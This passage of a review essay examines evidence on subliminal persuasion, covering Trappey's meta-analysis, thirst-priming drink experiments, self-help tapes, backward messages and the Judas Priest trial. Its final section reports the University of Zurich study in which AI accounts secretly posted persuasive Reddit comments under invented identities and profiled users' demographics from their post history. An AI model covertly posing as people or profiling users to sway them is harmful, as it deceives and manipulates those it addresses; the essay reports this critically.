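Weighting each of the 23 effect sizes by its number of people (3,565 in total) gives an average of 0.0042, close to Trappey's figure of 0.0045. The 95% confidence interval for Trappey's figure runs from −0.0615 to 0.0704. By this calculation, subliminal advertising has no detectable effect on choice.

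Trappey then tested whether the 23 results could all be estimates of one underlying effect. The test adds up how far each result lies from the average, again giving more weight to the precise ones. If the results differed only by chance, the sum should be about 22. It was 63.49, and a sum at least that large would occur by chance about seven times in a million.

Much of the excess came from the 1987 experiment on images hidden in advertisements. The results for Miller beer and Kraft cheese went clearly against the hidden image. Trappey removed these two and pooled the other 21 results, which gave a d of 0.1173, with an interval from 0.0418 to 0.1928.

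The abstract reports only this second result, converted into a correlation:

r = d / √(d² + 4) = 0.1173 / √(0.1173² + 4) = 0.0585

The same conversion for all 23 results gives an r of about 0.002. Someone who reads only the abstract won't learn that the correlation across all the results was about zero, or that Trappey removed two of them to get the published correlation.

Trappey kept the camera and pen results but removed the beer and cheese results from the same experiment, giving no reason except that they did not fit. Hidden images may really put people off some advertisements, and dropping the two most negative results was bound to raise the average. But a single average of the full pool is also inadequate, because the results disagree so much. The estimate from a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between experiments, would have been a better main result than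 either published figure. For all 23, that model gives a d of about 0.09, with an interval from about −0.03 to 0.22.

### How small a small effect is

Trappey calls the effect negligible and illustrates it as a rise in the "success rate" from 47% to 53%. An effect of that size might still be valuable to an advertiser. If 20% of cinema customers normally buy popcorn, a d of 0.117 would raise the share to about 25%, so the stand would sell almost a quarter more popcorn.

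Vicary's claim looks modest on this scale. A 57.5% rise from the same starting point of 20% would bring the share to 31.5%, a d of about 0.27. Trappey compares the pooled effect of subliminal advertising with aspirin's effect on heart attacks. The aspirin effect has an r of 0.03, about half that of subliminal advertising, and doctors have prescribed aspirin because of it.

So the useful question is whether the effect is real, and that turns out to depend heavily on one line of Trappey's table.

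### A doubtful minus sign

The line concerns the whisky advertisement, from a 1985 article by Kilbourne, Painton and Ridley. Trappey prints its effect size as −0.2942, which would mean that the hidden image put people off. But Trappey also marks the result with a plus sign, which the table's note defines as a statistically significant result in favour of subliminal advertising. With 355 people, an effect of this size is significant in either direction, so it is impossible to tell from the arithmetic which sign is wrong.

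According to Blackwell and Halasz, an image of a nude woman hidden in the whisky advertisement in the 1985 experiment significantly raised evaluations on all the scales used, including a behavioural one, while a hidden image in the cigarette advertisement made no significant difference. Trappey's table has the same pattern, with an effect near zero for Marlboro and a significant one for Chivas Regal. This suggests the whisky figure should be positive.

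If so, the error is in Trappey's calculation as well as in print, because the published pooled result of 0.0045 comes out only if the whisky result is negative. A rating scale on which lower numbers were more favourable might explain the minus sign, but that is a guess. Blackwell and Halasz's account is second-hand and may not refer to the measure Trappey used. The direction of the whisky result remains unresolved until someone checks it against the averages in the 1985 article.

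Another pair of entries looks odd because Trappey marks an effect of 0.3902 as significant but a larger one of 0.4067 as not significant, though both are 1981 results from 106 people each. Unequal groups or different statistical tests could explain this.

### Counting the same people more than once

The total of 3,565 participants probably counts some people more than once. Ten of the results come from one article, each with 106 people, and four come from another, each with 425. Most likely the same 106 people judged all the snacks in the first article and the same 425 judged all the advertisements in the second. If so, the meta-analysis includes at most 1,336 different people.

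This matters more the more closely one person's answers agree. Four answers from one person are almost as informative as answers from four people if someone's reaction to the beer advertisement doesn't help predict their reaction to the pen, but the extra answers add little if people who dislike one altered picture tend to dislike them all. Trappey treated every result as independent, which gives the narrowest possible interval under these assumptions. The most cautious alternative is to average the results from each group of people and count the group once, which makes the interval about 1.6 times as wide.

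The table below shows the pooled result with the whisky result counted first as negative and then as positive. The figures are approximate because each result is weighted by its number of people.

| Results pooled | Whisky negative, as printed | Whisky positive |
|---|---|---|
| All 23, treated as independent | 0.004 (−0.061 to 0.070) | 0.063 (−0.003 to 0.128) |
| Without beer and cheese, treated as independent | 0.118 (0.043 to 0.193) | 0.195 (0.120 to 0.270) |
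| All 23, each group counted once | −0.022 (−0.129 to 0.085) | 0.134 (0.027 to 0.241) |
| Without beer and cheese, each group counted once | 0.060 (−0.048 to 0.167) | 0.216 (0.109 to 0.323) |

With the printed minus sign, Trappey's small effect is no longer distinguishable from zero when each group is counted only once. With a plus sign, three of the four intervals exclude zero and the fourth barely includes it. None of the estimates is much above 0.2, so the data are evidence against a large effect, but they are not enough to determine whether there is a small one.

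Trappey deserves some credit for printing all 23 effect sizes, which lets other people repeat the calculation with different studies. Trappey argues that this is one advantage of meta-analysis, and it isn't possible with a narrative review.

### Mostly hidden pictures

Seventeen of the 23 results in the meta-analysis, with 93% of the 3,565 people, come from studies of embeds, which are words or images worked into a still picture such as a magazine advertisement. People usually cite the meta-analysis, however, as evidence about messages flashed too fast to see.

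An embed stays on the page as long as the reader looks at the page. Blackwell and Halasz note that many people can find one once they know it is there, and that Moore regards embeds as merely unattended. Brannon and Brock describe an experiment in which Vokey and Read hid the word "sex" three or four times in holiday slides. None of the viewers reported seeing the word, and they remembered those slides no better than the others. Epley and colleagues left embeds out of their review because they considered the method already discredited.

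The other six results come from experiments that presented the stimuli between 5 and 180 times, which is closer to what Vicary described. All six are positive, and their average d, weighted by number of participants, is 0.33, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.57. Trappey similarly reported that the largest effects came from experiments that used films.

This apparent support for Vicary is fragile. The six results involve only 262 people, and none was significant by itself. The two largest come from the detergent experiment, which, according to Blackwell and Halasz, Moore criticised for improper statistics and for having no evident safeguard against the experimenters' expectations. Without the detergents, the pooled d falls to 0.25 and the interval, from −0.02 to 0.53, includes zero. Picking out these six after seeing the results is also open to the same objection as removing the beer and the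 cheese.

The chocolate experiment was too small to establish much. George and Luther subtitled their article "Negative evidence", yet Trappey computed a d of 0.41 from it. With 37 people, the confidence interval runs from about −0.23 to 1.06, a range that includes both zero and an effect several times as large as the one Vicary claimed. The Indiana television test remains better evidence against flashed advertisements, even though it did not qualify for the meta-analysis.

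### What counted as a choice

Trappey took the definition of choice from a psychological thesaurus, where it includes a "tendency to select one alternative over another". The meta-analysis therefore includes many results that are not choices in the everyday sense. In ten of the 23 results, people said what they intended to buy, and in four they said which advertisement they preferred. Those 14 results account for 77% of the 3,565 participants.

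Blackwell and Halasz also point out that Trappey's definition counts brand preference as choice. They accept that subliminal advertising may slightly influence what people believe about a product, but do not think anyone has shown that it affects purchases. Brannon and Brock add that there was no evidence of subliminal effects lasting more than a few minutes, which would rarely be long enough for a shopper to reach the product in a store.

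Readers also cannot tell how many of the results were truly subliminal. If some people noticed the nude in the whisky advertisement, for example, their answers are evidence about the effect of a visible image, not a subliminal one. Trappey scored each experiment from 0 to 4, with one point each for a control group, random assignment, a defined threshold of awareness and an awareness measure after the experiment. The scores did not correlate significantly with effect size, but the paper does not list them.

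### Missing studies and later estimates

Trappey looked for unpublished work to reduce publication bias, but found no dissertation that met the rules for inclusion. At least one relevant student project existed, a 1981 master's report from Oklahoma State University. *Exploratory study on the effectiveness of embedding in advertising* tested 69 marketing students and found that they preferred advertisements with embeds little more often than chance would predict. The adviser was William Kilbourne, presumably the Kilbourne of the 1985 article. He also advised Brammer, whose *Attitudinal impact of sexual embedding in print advertising* randomly assigned 74 students to see advertisements with or without embeds and found no significant effect on their attitudes.

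Adding 69 people with an effect of about zero would barely change the pooled estimate. But if two null results from one university ended up in its library while a significant result appeared in the *Journal of Advertising*, other university libraries may hold similar reports.

No later meta-analysis of subliminal advertising seems to have replaced Trappey's, though one may exist. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, 2023) covers the broader subject of priming, in which exposure to a word or idea influences what people do next. It compares concepts such as money or national symbols with behavioural ones such as "achieve".

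Statistical methods have also improved. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) applied newer corrections for publication bias and other errors to 538 estimates of how much ordinary, visible advertising increases sales, and the pooled effect shrank more than fivefold. Trappey made no such correction, and nine articles would provide very little data for the newer methods.

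## Later laboratory experiments on thirst and brand choice

A subliminal message that has no effect on most people might still influence someone who already wants the advertised product. Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) tested this in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* by flashing the name of a drink at volunteers and then offering them a choice between that drink and another. Their results are the strongest reason not to rule out subliminal advertising entirely.

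### The Lipton Ice experiments

The volunteers did a computer task that kept their attention on the screen. In the first experiment, the words "Lipton Ice", a brand of iced tea, flashed up 25 times for 23 milliseconds each. The researchers had picked Lipton Ice because a questionnaire showed that people thought it quenched thirst well but seldom named it as their favourite. A control group saw flashes of "Npeic Tol", a nonsense string made of nearly the same letters. Everyone then made a virtual choice between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. Stroebe writes in Scientific American that the "Lipton Ice" flashes made people choose the brand far more often, but only if they were thirsty.

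In the second experiment the researchers found a pretext to give half the volunteers salt drops, to make them thirsty. These are the approximate shares who then chose Lipton Ice:

| | "Lipton Ice" flashed | Nonsense flashed |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | More than 80% | 30% |
| Not thirsty | About 50% | 20% |

The gap among thirsty people is about 50 percentage points, which is an effect size (d) of more than 1. Vicary's popcorn claim corresponds to a d of about 0.27, and Trappey's pooled estimates were even smaller. So either a flash has a much larger effect in the right circumstances than Vicary claimed, or the experiment overestimated the effect.

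By these figures, the flashes also shifted the choices of people who were not thirsty by about 30 points. Thirst seems to have strengthened the effect in this experiment, but the figures don't show that the flashes work only on thirsty people.

The evidence that nobody saw the words is open to question. Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013), in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, note that the advertising experiments, including this one, tested awareness by asking participants what they had noticed, having them identify the flashed word, or both. Critics say both methods underestimate awareness.

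### Why thirst and habit would matter

In an earlier experiment, published in 2001, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues flashed the words "cola" and "drink" at students, who became more likely to ask for a drink but, puzzlingly, no more likely to ask for cola. A year later Joel and Grant Cooper hid the word "thirsty" and pictures of cola cans in an episode of *The Simpsons*, and its viewers felt thirstier than people who watched the unaltered episode.

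According to Stroebe, a shopper who wants a drink will probably buy the first brand that comes to mind, and a recent flash brings one brand to mind slightly faster. The flash makes no difference to people who don't want a drink, or to people who always buy Coca-Cola, since that name already comes to mind first. It can help only a brand that the shopper likes but does not habitually buy, and only if the brand is available before the effect wears off.

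In 2011 Thijs Verwijmeren, working with Karremans, Stroebe and Daniël Wigboldus, tested the role of habit. The flashes made thirsty people more likely to choose Lipton iced tea if they liked it but did not drink it regularly, but had no such effect on people whose favourite drink it was. This fits the habit explanation, but the same result would occur if nearly everyone in the second group chose the tea anyway, since the flashes could then change few choices.

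In 2009, Christina Bermeitinger and colleagues avoided the problem of habit by inventing two brands of dextrose pills. They told participants that the pills might affect concentration, flashed one brand's logo during a computer game, and offered both brands in the breaks. The more tired people said they were, the more they favoured the brand whose logo had flashed. Tiredness seems to have had the same role as thirst in the other experiments.

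A subliminal flash can also make people less likely to choose a brand, depending on the scene in which it appears. Stroebe and colleagues flashed "Lipton Ice" during a funny scene from *Madagascar* and a disturbing one from *Trainspotting*, a film about heroin addicts. Compared with a control group, thirsty viewers of the first clip wanted more Lipton Ice, and thirsty viewers of the second chose it less often.

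Each added condition, such as thirst, liking, habit or mood, gives a researcher another way to divide participants and another chance to find a subgroup in which the flash appears to work. Preregistration would show which subgroup the researcher had expected to respond. A commentary in UnHerd points out that the 2006 study was not preregistered, describes it as statistically suspect and predicts that it would not replicate.

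### Flashing the need instead of the brand

Strahan, Spencer and Zanna (2002), in *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, had already tried flashing words about thirst itself. In their first experiment, 81 students who had gone three hours without food or drink ate some cookies, and half then drank as much water as they liked. The students then did a task that required telling words from non-words. Between trials, the computer flashed "thirst" and "dry", or the neutral words "pirate" and "won", for about 16 milliseconds, 26 times in all. A row of x's immediately replaced each word to make it harder to see.

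Finally, the students tasted two very sweet drinks. The thirst words led students who had not had water to drink more, and made no detectable difference among those who had. However, the direct test of whether the two groups responded differently was inconclusive, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the words increased drinking than that the effect requires thirst.

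The second experiment added visible advertisements. Thirty-five thirsty students saw one for Super-Quencher, which promised to quench thirst, and one for PowerPro, which promised to restore electrolytes. They could then take nine discount coupons in any mix of the two drinks. Students shown the flashed thirst words took an average of 5.3 Super-Quencher coupons, compared with 4.3 for the others. Two follow-up studies, with 69 and 57 participants, gave similar results. Across all three studies, 70% of the people who got thirst words took more coupons for Super-Quencher than for PowerPro, compared with 50% of those who got neutral words.

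A 20-point difference is still large for an advertiser. The coupon experiment alone was barely statistically significant, but chance would produce a pooled difference this large only about once in 400 tries. A third experiment, with 90 students, tested a different need. A flashed picture of a sad face made an advertisement for a cheerful band more persuasive, but only to students who expected to meet someone soon and so had a reason to improve their mood.

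Strahan and colleagues also used a stricter test of awareness than asking people what they had noticed. They had 46 other students do the task and pick the flashed word from four options after each trial. These students picked the thirst words 24.6% of the time when the words had appeared and 26.1% when they had not, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

One follow-up study compared the invisible words with the same words shown for 300 milliseconds, long enough to read. Of the people shown the invisible thirst words, 64% preferred Super-Quencher, compared with 66% of those shown the visible ones, so making the words invisible did not strengthen the effect. Strahan and colleagues suggest that people resist a message if they realise it is influencing them, and a student who reads "thirst" in the middle of a vocabulary task has little reason to suspect any influence.

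Verwijmeren and colleagues later studied the reverse case, in which people know about the attempt but cannot see the message. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the researchers flashed drink brands for 17 milliseconds at 173 students, and a warning beforehand seemed to protect them. Together, the two studies suggest that hiding the intent matters more than hiding the stimulus. But the link between the warning and the choice was obvious in the later experiment, so a general warning might protect people less in everyday life.

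### How long a flash lasts

The subliminal effects that psychologists understand best are very brief. Anthony Greenwald put their duration at "perhaps as little as one-tenth of a second" (University of Washington, *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior*, 1996). Muscarella and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect with familiar logos such as McDonald's. A logo shown for 17 milliseconds helped people recognise the brand's name faster five seconds later, but only by about 26 milliseconds on a response that took more than half a second. The researchers called these logos "minimally conscious" because people might have noticed part of them.

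Choosing a drink takes longer than that, so we need to explain why the effect persisted in the thirst experiments. *Can Ideas Activate Behavior?* (Sanders, 2017) reviews research on goals that suggests one explanation. An idea that a person has merely perceived fades quickly, but an active goal can grow stronger until the person satisfies it. This could explain why "thirst" still affected thirsty students minutes later. It explains the Lipton Ice result less well, because a brand name is not a goal.

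Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, directly tested whether the effect lasts. In their first study, flashing the name of a less popular brand raised thirsty people's intentions to buy it over a market leader. In the second, the flashes changed which brand thirsty people chose in a simulated shop. The third study used the same design but left 15 minutes between the flashes and the choice, and the effect disappeared. That null result could partly be due to chance, so it does not establish exactly when the effect ends, but it fits Brannon and Brock's doubt that the effect would last until a shopper reached the store.

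### Attempts to repeat the result

In 2015 the BBC tried a version of the Lipton experiment on the audience of a Radio 4 science programme, as Marsden (2015) describes in *Kingsman*. Everyone got a bag of crisps to make them thirsty. Half the audience, chosen at random, then watched a clip from the television drama *Spooks* with "Lipton" flashed for 10 milliseconds every five seconds, while the other half watched the normal clip. When offered Lipton tea or a bottle of water, 46% of the first group chose Lipton, compared with 37% of the second.

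The BBC experiment had 98 participants. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the 9-point difference runs from about −10 to 28 points, which is compatible with no effect and with a commercially valuable one, but not with the 50-point gap of 2006. Neither Marsden's statement that it worked, "sort of", nor UnHerd's that the BBC found nothing is therefore quite right. Leaving out people with strong feelings for or against Lipton did not produce a significant result either, although those who remained should have been the easiest to sway.

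A larger attempt also failed. Lynn Huestegge of the University of Würzburg reported it in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* at a conference in 2024. In the first experiment, the researchers flashed either a well-known drink brand or a comparable non-word to 230 participants, some thirsty and some not. Some results suggested an effect. In the second experiment, they made all 146 participants as thirsty as they could and found no effect.

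If half of those 146 saw the brand, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a gap of 50 percentage points, and very probably one of 30. It would have missed a 10-point gap about three times in four, and detecting one reliably takes almost 400 people in each group. A defender could also object that a well-known brand is the wrong choice, since many participants might already buy it out of habit. That objection is fair only if someone measured their habits. It also shows how the extra conditions make the claim harder to refute.

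### What has happened to priming research

The thirst experiments are part of a wider body of research on priming, some of which has held up well. Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet (2009), in *Mechanisms of Masked Priming*, pooled experiments in which a hidden word or number came just before a visible one. People responded faster or more accurately when the two were related, as with "cat" and "dog". The meaning of the hidden word probably contributed to this effect. This is good evidence for subliminal perception, but the experiments measured only simple responses, such as pressing a button.

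Experiments on priming larger behaviours have replicated much less reliably. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues had students unscramble sentences containing words about old age, and the students then walked away more slowly. Sanders describes how a team led by Stéphane Doyen repeated the experiment in 2012 and found the slowing only when the experimenters expected it. A year later Christine Harris and colleagues failed to reproduce two other experiments, in which words about achievement had improved people's scores on a word search.

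Sanders then pooled 682 effects of priming on behaviour and got an average d of 0.42, which fell to 0.27 after a correction for publication bias. Sanders concludes that the effect is probably real but overestimated. The correction adds estimated results for small studies with weak effects that seem to have gone unpublished, but it doesn't correct for other flaws in the studies. Many of the effects also come from words that people could plainly see, as in the walking experiment, so the average doesn't measure subliminal persuasion.

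### The case for keeping the question open

In 1999, before any of these experiments on thirst, Epley and colleagues argued that researchers had demonstrated several of the steps an advertiser would need. For example, graduate students rated their own research ideas lower after a subliminal flash of their adviser's scowling face. Bargh's 1996 paper reported that flashed photographs of black faces made white participants react with more hostility when their computer appeared to lose their work. Epley and colleagues added that an effect can be real even if it appears only under ideal laboratory conditions, so it would be an exaggeration to call subliminal influence on consumers impossible.

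The sceptics replied that advertisers cannot create those conditions. The later research has helped both sides. It supplied the evidence about consumer choices that was missing in 1999, but one of the best-known experiments in Bargh's paper then failed to replicate. That experiment used visible words, so its failure does not refute the experiment with faces, but it is a reason to trust the paper less.

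The choices offered also made the flash more likely to have an effect. Strahan and colleagues selected two drinks that people in a pilot test had rated equally, and Karremans and colleagues offered tea or water to people who had no strong attachment to the tea. When someone is almost indifferent, a very slight influence can reverse the choice. A shopper who can see the price and a whole shelf of other brands is less likely to be that indifferent. An effect of a few points may well exist among thirsty people who choose within minutes, but the two later attempts to reproduce the Lipton result give little reason to expect anything near the 50-point gap.

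## Subliminal self-help tapes and the effect of expecting an effect

The thirst experiments suggest, at most, that a flashed word can sway someone's choice of drink for a few minutes. Long before those experiments, shops were selling cassettes of inaudible speech that their makers promised would change people's lives. A committee of the US National Research Council assessed these products in 1991, in the National Academies' *Subliminal Self-Help*. One typical tape, *Building Self-Confidence*, cost $12.95 and sounded like surf and seagulls. According to its brochure, the surf covered sentences such as "I am a secure person", each repeated hundreds of times an hour, and the listener's subconscious would pick them up. Customers could play the tape while driving, watching television or sleeping.

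By one estimate, Americans spent $50 million on subliminal self-help tapes in 1987, and about 2,000 firms and individuals in the United States and Canada were soon producing them. A Michigan company's catalogue listed more than 100 programmes, including tapes for acne, bowling, astral projection and restoring hearing. The company sold separate tapes for people who wanted a divorce and people who wanted to avoid one.

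In a statement reproduced by Brannon and Brock, one manufacturer promised as many as 85,000 affirmations on a 60-minute cassette, or almost 24 a second. Nobody can say "I am a secure person" that fast, so some firms sped up the voice until it became an unintelligible whine.

### Whether the tapes contained any messages

In 1988, the psychologist Philip Merikle looked for the hidden speech on four companies' tapes. He made about 40 spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time, and found no sign of speech in any of them. Vokey argues that a sound too faint for equipment more sensitive than the ear to detect cannot affect anyone. But the National Academies committee warned that spectrograms can miss very weak speech, and that human hearing may be better at picking it out. Merikle had therefore also asked people to tell apart two commercial cassettes that were identical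 except that, according to the manufacturer, only one contained messages. They could not reliably tell which was which.

Subliminal effects seem to require a stimulus that people can detect at least by guessing. In 1984 Jim Cheesman and Merikle had people name a patch of colour just after a colour word flashed on the screen. When the word was easy to read, people named the patch about 95 milliseconds faster if it matched the word than if it did not. With shorter flashes, people said they could not see the word but guessed it correctly 66% of the time, when chance was 25%, and the difference fell to about 40 milliseconds. With the shortest flashes, guesses were no better than chance and the difference was less than 10 milliseconds. Listeners who cannot tell a subliminal tape from plain surf are also guessing at chance.

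Merikle tested only a handful of tapes, so others may have contained detectable speech. Many customers were also sure that their tapes worked. One man from Maine wrote to a manufacturer's magazine that he had found a new job and tripled his salary soon after receiving *Wealth and Prosperity*.

### Swapping the labels

The committee did not doubt that such customers were sincere. People who resolve to change something often improve no matter which method they choose, just as some feel better after signing up for psychotherapy but before the first session. After weeks of daily listening, they may also be reluctant to admit that they have wasted their money. The committee thought expectation was perhaps the most important reason customers believed the tapes had helped, and compared its effect to the hunger that viewers reported after the Canadian "Phone now" broadcast.

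Greenwald, Spangenberg, Pratkanis and Eskenazi (1991), in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, mislabelled some participants' tapes to separate the effect of expectation from the effect of the tape's contents. They ran the experiment three times, with 237 participants in total, all of whom wanted the improvement the tapes promised. The National Academies committee describes what was apparently the first run. Volunteers recruited through newspaper advertisements took tests of memory and self-esteem. Each then received a commercial tape of classical music that, according to its maker, contained hidden suggestions for improving either memory or self-esteem. Half got a correctly labelled tape, and the rest got a memory tape labelled as a self-esteem tape or the reverse. They listened every day for five weeks, as the manufacturer recommended, and took the tests again. The experiment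 was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the staff who dealt with them knew which tape anyone had.

Someone's memory score might rise over those weeks because the hidden suggestions work (c), because the label makes the person expect a better memory (e), or because of something that affects everyone, such as practice at the tests (p). If these effects simply add up, the average gains on the memory test are:

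| Suggestions on the tape | Labelled "memory" | Labelled "self-esteem" |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | p + c + e | p + c |
| Self-esteem | p + e | p |

The difference between the rows is c, the effect of the content, and the difference between the columns is e, the effect of the label. A customer who compares life before and after the tape sees only the total, p + c + e. Comparing people who have a tape with people who have none removes p but leaves c and e mixed. Comparing the tape with a blank one that has the same label would isolate c, but it could not measure e because everyone would expect the same thing.

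Neither kind of tape produced its claimed effect, since memory and self-esteem scores both rose regardless of which tape people had. More than a third of the participants still believed they had improved in the respect named on the label, so the label changed what they believed about themselves without producing the matching improvement in their scores.

In the first run, about half of the participants believed they had improved in the way their tape's label named, though some might have said so with any tape. Deseret News' *Inaudible subliminal tapes bring intangible results, study says* reported in 1990 that people with tapes labeled "self-esteem" were almost three times as likely to report better self-esteem as people with tapes labeled "memory". If both figures describe the same answers, a little under a fifth of the "memory" group also reported better self-esteem, so the label made a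 difference of roughly 30 percentage points. The newspaper also quoted George Thompson, who defended the tapes, as saying, "Most people who use them feel they're effective." He may well have been right, but the experiment showed that people can feel this way about a mislabeled tape.

Greenwald and colleagues call the general rise in scores a placebo effect, but it could also have come from taking the tests twice or from being in a study. Everyone had a tape, so the study could not separate these explanations. Merikle and Skanes (1992), in *Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, compared commercial weight-loss tapes, placebo tapes and no tapes in three groups of overweight women who believed that subliminal tapes might help them. The researchers weighed everyone once a week for five weeks, and all three groups lost about the same amount. Expecting a tape to help made no visible difference to the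 women's weight, and being weighed every week may have been enough to cause the loss.

The label-swap experiments could easily have missed a small effect, such as an effect size (d) of 0.2. If the 237 people were split evenly between the two kinds of content, the pooled data had about an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.36, and a higher chance if the analysis adjusted for the first round of tests. The experiments also tested only products on sale, not every possible subliminal recording. If these tapes were like the ones Merikle examined, they may have contained no subliminal messages of either kind.

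The National Academies committee found "neither theoretical foundation nor experimental evidence" for the claim that the existing tapes improved performance. Short-lived effects on naming colours gave no reason to expect lasting changes in smoking or depression. The committee accepted that somebody might one day make a tape with detectable messages, which would then deserve a proper trial.

### Backward messages in music

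While companies were selling tapes with hidden messages as therapy, some preachers were warning that rock musicians hid satanic messages in their records. Gary Greenwald, a California pastor and not the psychologist who tested the tapes, toured North America playing records backwards so audiences could hear the messages. Listeners supposedly absorbed them unconsciously when the records played forwards. After Greenwald held a rally and record-smashing in Lethbridge, Alberta, a local radio announcer asked John Vokey and Don Read, psychologists at the university there, whether listeners could absorb messages this way.

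Vokey and Read recorded sentences, reversed them and played them to 65 students, who answered questions about each one:

| Question about the reversed speech | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Is the speaker male or female? | 98.9% | 50% |
| Are these two men the same speaker? | 78.5% | 50% |
| Is it English, French or German? | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Did the sentence contain this word? | 55.8% | 50% |
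| Is it a question or a statement? | 52.1% | 50% |
| Do these two sentences mean the same? | 44.8% | 50% |
| Would it make sense played forwards? | 45.2% | 50% |
| Is it a nursery rhyme, Christian, satanic, pornographic or an advertisement? | 19.4% | 20% |

The students could tell a lot about the voice but almost nothing about the meaning. They judged the speaker's sex and, at the same time and from the same recordings, whether the sentence was a question, so inattention cannot explain the gap. The two scores of about 45% are reliably below chance, which pure guessing would not normally produce. The low score for the paired sentences has a simple explanation. Sentences with the same meaning were worded differently, one active and one passive, so students who judged by sound would tend to say that their meanings differed. The other low score is harder to explain, but it is not evidence that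 the students understood the sentences.

Vokey and Read also used a spelling test to check whether people understood reversed speech unconsciously, without being able to report its meaning. Students heard reversed sentences such as "A saxophone is a reed instrument" and then wrote down words read aloud to them, some of which had two spellings, such as "read" and "reed". In earlier research, people who heard such a sentence forwards were more likely to choose the rarer spelling, even if they didn't recognise the word as one they had heard before. The reversed sentences had no effect on which spelling the students chose.

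But audiences did hear something at Greenwald's rallies. Vokey and Read reversed recordings of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem *Jabberwocky* and the 23rd Psalm, and listened until they could make out phrases, including "I saw Satan" and "Saw a girl with a weasel in her mouth". The students then listened for phrases from both recordings. They agreed with the experimenters about whether a phrase was in the passage in 84.6% of cases, so whether they heard a suggested phrase depended on how well it fit the sounds.

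They also had to know what to listen for. After the students had heard the *Jabberwocky* recording five times, the experimenters named one more phrase, and 83.1% of the students then heard it. Of those, 81.5% said they had not noticed it before. Greenwald likewise told audiences each message before playing it.

Some backward messages are real. Vokey describes a passage on Pink Floyd's *The Wall* that, when reversed, congratulates the listener on finding the secret message. But Vokey and Read argue mainly that finding a message does not show that it has any effect. Greenwald exhibited records and Wilson Bryan Key exhibited advertisements as if this proved the effect, but even a musician's signed confession would show only that the musician had tried to influence listeners. Journalists repeatedly missed this distinction. One headline said that professors had found no satanic messages in rock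 music, but the professors had never looked for any.

### The Judas Priest trial

A Nevada court considered the same distinction in 1990. In December 1985 two young men, Raymond Belknap and James Vance, attempted suicide after hours of drinking, smoking marijuana and listening to *Stained Class*, an album by the British heavy metal band Judas Priest. Belknap died that day and Vance about three years later. Their families sued the band and CBS Records, alleging that the words "Do it", hidden in one song, had contributed to the suicides.

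A case about audible lyrics would probably have failed, because the US Constitution's First Amendment protects them as free speech. Judge Jerry Carr Whitehead ruled before the trial that the amendment did not protect subliminal messages, since people cannot consider, answer or avoid a message they don't notice. Timothy Moore, who testified for the defence, argues in *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony* (Skeptical Inquirer, 1996) that the ruling makes sense only if a subliminal message can have the power the families attributed to it, which was the question in dispute.

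According to Moore, the families had to show that the words were on the record, that someone had put them there on purpose, that they were subliminal, and that they had contributed to the suicides. The judge accepted that the sound was there but thought it was an accident, caused by a guitar chord coinciding with the singer's breath. He also accepted that it was subliminal, because an ordinary listener could not make it out until someone had isolated and amplified it. Moore objects that such a sound may not register in the mind at all. Only tests on listeners could have settled that, and neither side presented any.

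The families' main witness on the effect was Howard Shevrin, a psychologist who had studied subliminal perception for over 20 years. Shevrin argued that a hidden command is especially powerful because people mistake it for their own impulse. When a defence lawyer asked for the research behind this opinion, Shevrin referred to "hundreds of experiments". Asked to name one, he eventually mentioned three or four, none of which, according to Moore, came close to showing a subliminal command changing someone's motives. Moore adds that if Shevrin were right, self-help tapes should work very well, since their users already want to do what the tapes suggest. Pratkanis, another defence witness, told the court about the label-swap experiment.

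Parts of the families' evidence also conflicted with each other. A school counsellor testified that Vance had told her, "We got a message." If Vance had noticed a message, it was not subliminal, so Shevrin's theory did not apply.

The judge ruled for the band on 24 August 1990. According to UDaily, the families had proved neither intent nor causation. The University of Michigan's *Are subliminal messages legal?* quotes the judge as writing that the research did not establish that subliminal stimuli, "even if perceived, may precipitate conduct of this magnitude". He also noted that both men had already been at high risk of suicide for other reasons. Vokey, who also helped the defence, writes that the band won only because nobody could prove the words were deliberate, and Brannon and Brock say that the verdict left open whether subliminal messages can lead to suicide. Both accounts leave out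 the finding on causation. The defence had cost CBS hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judas Priest Verdict Offers Small Comfort to Music Industry* (1990). A similar suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne ended without a trial in 1991, because the parents could not show that the record contained a hidden message.

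## The undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit, 2024 to 2025

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum with almost four million users. The researchers said they had done this deliberately, whereas the Judas Priest case depended partly on whether anyone had hidden a message on purpose. A released archive contains 1,532 of the comments, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783.

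People who post on r/ChangeMyView ask others to persuade them, so they could see the comments and knew the comments were meant to change their minds. They did not know that an AI was writing to them or that they were in an experiment. Some of the accounts invented personal histories. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, by the forum's volunteer moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the identities the AI assumed.

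### How the forum records a changed mind

A user of r/ChangeMyView posts an opinion and invites objections. Direct replies to the post must challenge some part of the opinion. If a comment leads the poster to reconsider, the poster awards it a delta (∆), the mathematical symbol for change. The researchers measured persuasion by the share of comments that won a delta.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short draft without authors' names, describes the method. An AI model first filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of AI comment. The generic kind used only the post itself. For the personalised kind, a second model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third kind came from a model that the researchers had trained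 further on comments that had won deltas.

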